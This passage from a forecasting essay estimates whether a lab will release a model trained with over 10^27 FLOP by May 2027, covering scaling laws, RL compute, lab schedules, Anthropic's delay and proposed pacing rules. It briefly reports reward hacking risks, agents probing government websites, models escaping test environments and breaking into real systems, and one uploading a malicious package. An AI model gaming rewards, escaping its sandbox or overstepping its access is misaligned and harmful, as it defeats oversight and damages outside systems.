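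Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect any training done after pretraining. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their capability scores differ by 22 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes this gap largely to RL. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points less. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern. RL could therefore take a model past 10^27 FLOP without changing its pretraining loss.

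The curves are better evidence of what the labs want. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that progress on predicting text is the key to understanding progress in AI generally, which suggests that OpenAI's chief scientist has not given up on pretraining. He expects new transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70. If loss keeps falling from the unreleased model's 0.732 at the 2026 rate that Cotra and Denain measured, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in early February 2027 and 0.68 in late March. Better methods might be enough to get there, and Pachocki thinks a burst of them could come as soon as 2027, but a lab trying to get there quickly would have good reason to use more compute as well.

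### The supply of text and the cost of serving

A pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP needs a huge amount of text, a huge model, or both. *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (Vegesna, Baron and colleagues, 2026) uses a dataset of 30 trillion tokens as an example. The table shows how a lab with that much text could reach 10^27 FLOP through pretraining alone.

| Active parameters | Tokens processed | Passes over the text |
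|---|---|---|
| 1.0 trillion | 167 trillion | 5.6 |
| 1.7 trillion | 98 trillion | 3.3 |
| 2.9 trillion | 57 trillion | 1.9 |
| 5.6 trillion | 30 trillion | 1 |

Repeated text is less useful than new text, because the model begins to memorise it. Vegesna and colleagues describe this with a longer scaling law. For a single model, it is:

L = E + A / N^α + B / (UR)^β + P (R − 1)^δ (N / U^γ)^κ

U is the number of different tokens and R is the number of passes over them, so UR is the total number of tokens processed. The last term is the penalty for memorising, which is zero for a single pass and grows with the number of passes and with the size of the model relative to the text.

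With earlier training recipes, this penalty eventually outweighed the benefit, and more compute on the same text made the model worse. Vegesna and colleagues found that loss keeps falling if the lab also strengthens weight decay, a setting that holds the parameters closer to zero. They also average the predictions of several versions of the model saved during training, which uses no extra training compute. These are the developers' own results. Their settings stayed close to the best ones at 16 times the compute they had fitted, but all their runs were far smaller than current frontier runs, let alone one of 10^27 FLOP.

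A lab can reach 10^27 FLOP with two to six passes over its text, so it doesn't have to rely on the most ambitious extrapolations about repeated data. It can also train on images, video, and text written by other models. A shortage of text means a 10^27 FLOP run would improve the model somewhat less than the simple scaling law implies, but the shortage would be a much bigger problem at 10^28.

The lab could avoid repetition by training a larger model, but then each token would cost more to serve. A model with 5.6 trillion active parameters needs 5.6 times as much arithmetic per token as one with 1 trillion, and even 1 trillion is more than twice Nesov's latest guess for Anthropic's Opus 4. A small model is cheap to serve but has to be trained on the same text many times. The lab will therefore most likely compromise on a model from the middle rows of the table.

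The cost of serving a large model depends on the hardware. The model has to be spread over many chips, and it runs well only if fast links connect them. Nesov has argued that Google's Ironwood chips would let Google and Anthropic serve models of the size suited to 2026's training compute to all their users in 2026 and 2027. OpenAI, which doesn't have as many of Google's chips, might have to wait for an Nvidia system that will be widely available only in 2028 or 2029.

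If so, OpenAI has less reason than Google or Anthropic to pretrain a giant model for everyday use. It could still sell one at a high price, keep it for its own researchers, or use it to train smaller models. Such a model could count for the forecasting question if OpenAI announced it.

### Reinforcement learning on its own

Epoch AI calculates that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Labs responded by increasing RL compute very quickly from a low starting point. A comment on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* estimated in 2025 that RL compute had almost caught up with pretraining compute for Grok 4 and possibly for GPT-5, and warned that the boost from catching up would happen only once.

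Once RL uses about as much compute as pretraining, scaling up RL greatly increases the total. Suppose a model takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP, half of it for RL. Another tenfold increase in RL would bring that stage alone to 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, enough to pass the threshold without any increase in pretraining. A lab could also reach the threshold with smaller increases in both stages, for example by pretraining a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the estimated total for Grok 4, and using the same amount for RL.

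The RL half would take more chips than the pretraining half. At 40 per cent utilisation, 146,000 H100s can do the pretraining in 100 days in BF16. At 12.5 per cent, which is typical of RL, the same number of operations would take 468,000 H100s over the same period. Those 468,000 chips are about 7 per cent of the capacity that outside forecasts imply for OpenAI at the end of 2026. If a model with a trillion active parameters trains on all its attempts, 5 × 10^26 FLOP covers about 62 trillion tokens of attempts. That is roughly as much text as the old rule of thumb gives for an entire 10^27 FLOP pretraining run.

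Finding enough good tasks for that much practice is difficult. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, simulated settings where a model attempts tasks and receives rewards. According to 机器之心, Kaplan warns that a reward mistake in even one environment can teach a model to chase scores or behave in other misaligned ways, and that more intense training makes the damage worse. Labs will also find compute multipliers for RL, which could give them the next improvement without the full tenfold increase.

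RL is at least as likely as pretraining to take a model past 10^27 FLOP. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. A lab that agrees would put its spare chips into RL. A lab that accepted Pachocki's proposed limit on pretraining loss might do the same, and Kaplan expects such a limit to push developers towards heavier RL on smaller models. The limit could therefore rule out a very large pretraining run but still allow a model trained with more than 10^27 FLOP in total.

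## Whether a qualifying model would be finished and released in time

If everything goes quickly, a lab could start a new 10^27 FLOP run as late as 10 February 2027 and still announce the model by 31 May. At an ordinary pace, it would have to start by the first week of December 2026. Models that the labs have already pretrained, or are training now, are therefore much more likely to make the deadline than new ones. Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next large model until January, so that model would need both a fast run and a prompt announcement.

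### Working back from 31 May

The developer has to pretrain the model, post-train it with RL and other methods, test it for safety and announce it. Labs seldom publish dates for these stages, so outsiders infer most of their lengths from release dates.

Epoch estimates that pretraining usually takes about 100 days, and gw estimates three to four months. A lab can shorten it by using more chips. At 40 per cent utilisation in BF16, a 60-day run of 10^27 FLOP needs about 490,000 H100-equivalents, roughly half of OpenAI's Abilene site.

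The time between releases of models that share a base, or nearly share one, gives a rough idea of how long the later stages take. OpenAI released o3 four months after o1, and xAI released Grok 4 five months after Grok 3. Both intervals include testing as well as RL. GPT-4 took longer, about seven months from the end of training in August 2022 to its release in March 2023.

Testing can now go much faster than that. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack skills under the company's safety framework. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, when *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) described the strain it was putting on the company's chips. The launch therefore came within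 24 days of an unusually serious warning, although OpenAI must have begun testing the model before it disclosed the evidence.

| Stage | Fast case | Ordinary case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 60 days | 100 days | 120 days |
| RL and other post-training | 30 days | 45 days | 100 days |
| Safety testing and announcement | 20 days | 30 days | 60 days |
| Total | 110 days | 175 days | 280 days |
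| Latest start | 10 February 2027 | 7 December 2026 | 24 August 2026 |

The fast case assumes 30 days of RL, a figure not taken from any particular model. To finish that quickly, a lab would have to prepare the tasks during pretraining and try them out on early versions of the model. In the slow case, RL and testing together take just over five months, about the time between the releases of Grok 3 and Grok 4.

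A lab that builds on an existing model can start later, because Epoch includes the compute used to train the base model. Suppose a lab already has a model trained with 6 × 10^26 FLOP and adds the remaining 4 × 10^26 through RL. At 12.5 per cent utilisation, 500,000 H100-equivalents would need 75 days. With 20 days for testing, the lab could start as late as 25 February. Outsiders might not notice the upgrade, since it would look like another version of a familiar model.

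### Anthropic's January run

Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. The delay will last at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly so that Anthropic can better secure the model's parameters and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he could extend the delay if the company is "not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

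Pretraining could therefore start in January at the earliest. A 100-day run that began on 4 January would end on 14 April, leaving 47 days until 31 May for everything else. One that began on 31 January would end on 11 May, leaving 20 days. Depending on the start date, Anthropic would announce the model between 24 April and 21 May on the fast schedule, or between 28 June and 25 July on the ordinary schedule.

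The fast schedule would also require more chips than Anthropic seems to have used for its earlier models. If Nesov's guess of 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP is right, pretraining in 60 days would need about 730,000 H100-equivalents. That is 15 per cent of the capacity outsiders expected Anthropic to have at the end of 2026, nearly twice the share its largest earlier run probably used.

The six-week delay could decide the forecasting question. If Anthropic had started on 23 November instead of 4 January, the ordinary schedule would have ended on 17 May, two weeks before the deadline. But the delay will probably make little difference to AI progress. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports modelling by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, in which the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Lifland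 suspects that the model slightly underestimates the effect.

The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. If methods improve threefold a year, six weeks of progress lets a lab reach the same result with about an eighth less compute. That saving would lower Nesov's guess to 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, which is still above the threshold, so the delay is much more likely to make the model miss the May 2027 deadline than to bring it below 10^27 FLOP.

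*Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new model to improve future ones. Lifland expects this to have a larger effect than the pretraining delay. If Anthropic kept to it while AI gradually took over AI research, the median delay would be about two weeks for full automation of that research and about four weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work. The wait hardly affects whether a model meets the May 2027 deadline, because Anthropic can test and announce the model during that time.

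The pause on general release is a separate decision that applies to models Anthropic has already trained, although Johnson's article treats the two decisions as one. Amodei wrote that the company had held back some launches until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests, and had limited employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports the same pause. The pause will end when the classifiers are good enough, which may happen before the January model is ready.

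Some readers doubted that the pretraining delay was a sacrifice, though the timetable is the same whether or not it was. Under StanislavKrym's post, the commenter Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would now spend its chips on post-training, as it would have done anyway. The unreleased November model on Kaplan's charts fits that suggestion. Another commenter replied that if the delay were a sham, someone inside the company would probably expose it.

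Whether Anthropic extends the delay depends partly on how much it hurts the company. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading on 19 November, rose on the announcement. Investors are therefore not yet pushing the company to hurry.

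### The other labs' schedules

OpenAI has given no release date for the model whose loss Pachocki published on 22 November, but it has plenty of time to release it. If pretraining was complete by then, even the slow case's 160 days of RL and testing would end on 1 May. OpenAI might also have a newer base by the deadline. gw counted five or six months between Spud and the base of GPT-6.2 Astra, and if the next base takes as long, it would be ready between January and March 2027. However, this estimate is extrapolated from a single interval and doesn't indicate how much compute the newer base would use.

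OpenAI has paused training twice in 2026. In July it paused some training after a cyberattack on Hugging Face that *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (ABC News, 2026) describes as autonomous. In late September it paused training again, hours after disclosing that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on US government websites. According to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), the company promised to resume only when it was confident of additional safeguards, and expected to have to "hit pause" again. It released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks after the September pause.

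Another six-week pause would not matter much on the ordinary schedule, because the November model would still be ready in March. On the slow schedule, it would delay the release from 1 May to 12 June.

Press accounts of OpenAI's internal meetings are weaker evidence. Siddiqui relays a Bloomberg report that Sam Altman, the chief executive, discussed a coordinated voluntary pause with staff in September. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* describes a later meeting where he briefed employees on three proposals for slowing down, and expresses doubt that the labs could agree on one. OpenAI has not announced such a pause. A shortage of chips may be a more practical obstacle. In September the company stopped accepting new customers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to keep enough capacity for existing ones.

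SpaceX is the only company to have suggested a date for a likely candidate. It suggested January or February for Grok 5, after missing several earlier dates. In September, Musk publicly backed Amodei's call for a slowdown, but two months later he promised a stronger model.

Neither Google nor Meta is known to have given a date for its next flagship model. Google usually holds its developer conference in May and could announce one there, but that is speculation.

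The chances below are rough judgements of whether each model will be finished and released in time, regardless of its compute. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 are already out, so they meet the deadline.

| Model | What the developer has said | Chance of publication by 31 May |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's unreleased November model | It exists; no release date | 85% |
| Grok 5 | Perhaps January or February 2027 | 75% |
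| Anthropic's unreleased November model | It exists; general release of new models paused | 65% |
| Anthropic's January run | Pretraining starts in January at the earliest | 25% |

### Models that a lab announces but withholds

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview without putting it on general release. A 10^27 FLOP model announced the same way in May 2027 would very probably qualify, since Epoch accepts an announcement as publication. A system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and safety tests, should be enough even if no customer can use the model, because it identifies a finished model that Epoch can enter in its database. Epoch's list of the largest models has no entry for Mythos, so that case doesn't confirm whether Epoch would count such a model.

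It is less clear whether a point on a chart would count as an announcement. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published the losses of unreleased models without naming them. If OpenAI released its November model under a name in June 2027, someone could argue that the chart of 22 November 2026 counted as the announcement. Epoch would more naturally use the release date, which would be too late.

The question requires a trained model, so describing one in advance can't be sufficient. Otherwise, Grok 5 would have counted as published in November 2025, when Musk described its size to investors. This could matter if a lab announces an early version in May and keeps training it. A preview trained with 9 × 10^26 FLOP would not qualify, even if the finished version reached 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP in July, after the deadline.

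Withholding a model also hides its price and speed, which outsiders use to estimate compute. A withheld model might therefore meet the publication condition without Epoch ever estimating its compute.

### What could stop or postpone a run

Most of the measures that labs and politicians are discussing are still proposals. Those in force are voluntary, and none limits training compute.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Likely effect before June 2027 |
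|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | In force | Makes its January run likely to miss the deadline |
| Anthropic's release pause | In force | May turn a release into an announcement |
| OpenAI's practice of pausing after incidents | Used twice in 2026 | Could cost weeks |
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed in September | Audits, but no limit on size |
| Amodei's five principles for a law | Proposal | Very little |
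| Pachocki's common limits | Proposal | Little, unless the labs agree by February |

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed on 29 September, comes closest to a government measure. The administration uses "super intelligence" as a name for all AI. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An auditor might find a reason to delay a training run, but the company would still decide whether to go ahead.

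Outside evaluators now work inside Anthropic, including SecureBio, Accenture and METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. But as Amodei describes their role, they have no power to stop a training run.

Amodei wants Congress to go further. His five principles cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and the pace of frontier development. A company would have to assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model, and the government could block the training. The speed limit would make the company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Lifland estimates that this would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Like Anthropic's 14-day version, it would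 not prevent the company from announcing the model during the wait.

The two main proposals for controlling the pace of AI development are for governments to cap the compute that a lab uses for AI research and development, or to block the training and deployment of models above certain capability levels until their safeguards improve. Amodei says he is open to both but prefers the blocking rule, because it gives labs a reason to make their models safer. Lifland prefers the cap. A cap would restrict large runs more directly, though a lab could still use most of its allowance on one model.

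The chance that a new federal law stops a 10^27 FLOP run before the deadline is probably below 2 per cent. The new Congress, in which the Democrats will have a majority, meets in January, and Johnson reports that their House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, has called AI regulation a top priority. But for a law to affect a run before June, Congress would have to pass a bill, President Trump would have to sign it or be overridden, an agency would have to write procedures, and a case would have to arise, all within five months. Trump said in September that the US would not be "putting on brakes".

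Pachocki's proposal could work without a law. As Davidmanheim quotes it, developers would commit not to cross a limit "based on perplexity and other measurements" until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. Pachocki's example of such a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

OpenAI could reach a limit of 0.70 as early as February, but the labs have not agreed on a number, a common test or a date. A lab that reached the limit could still add compute through RL.

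On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman made a broader proposal to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. But they also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", so the proposal gives little reason to expect OpenAI to forgo a larger training run in the next six months.

### The objections to slowing down

Trump told reporters that those who want brakes "want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot". Axios reported that David Sacks, who has advised him on AI, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading companies would use the rules to protect their own position. Anthropic could indeed afford to comply with a rule requiring licensed testers and embedded evaluators more easily than a start-up could. Sacks's objection is weaker against Anthropic's own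 delay, which places no burden on its rivals.

In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) asked only that labs slow the rate at which they improve their models, so that work on the risks could keep up. Amodei shares part of the case against slowing, and opposes a full pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because AI has great benefits, and because he thinks developers can build it safely. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel called the September appeal dubious in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026), and considers the view that superintelligence would kill everyone "extremely incorrect".

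The disagreement about China depends largely on how much time the American lead allows. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, which leaves room for delays of a few weeks. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the lead. He therefore wants the US to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a deal with China. If the talks failed, he would want American labs to resume as slowly as they could without losing.

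Other critics expect little from voluntary restraint. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the AI industry can't be relied on to restrain itself, and notes that Amodei's worries were not serious enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. He writes that independent monitors work in banking because the government can punish a bank. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the proposed legislation but considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". If these critics are right, a lab with a strong commercial reason for a 10^27 FLOP run will probably go ahead with it.

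Another accident is more likely than any of these proposals to postpone a run. Over the summer, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta escaped their test environments, and some broke into real systems. Gangwar mentions that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that Python programmers download code from. Both of OpenAI's training pauses followed incidents of this kind. After a six-week pause in the spring, a lab could still release a nearly finished model in time, but a run that began in January would almost certainly miss the deadline.
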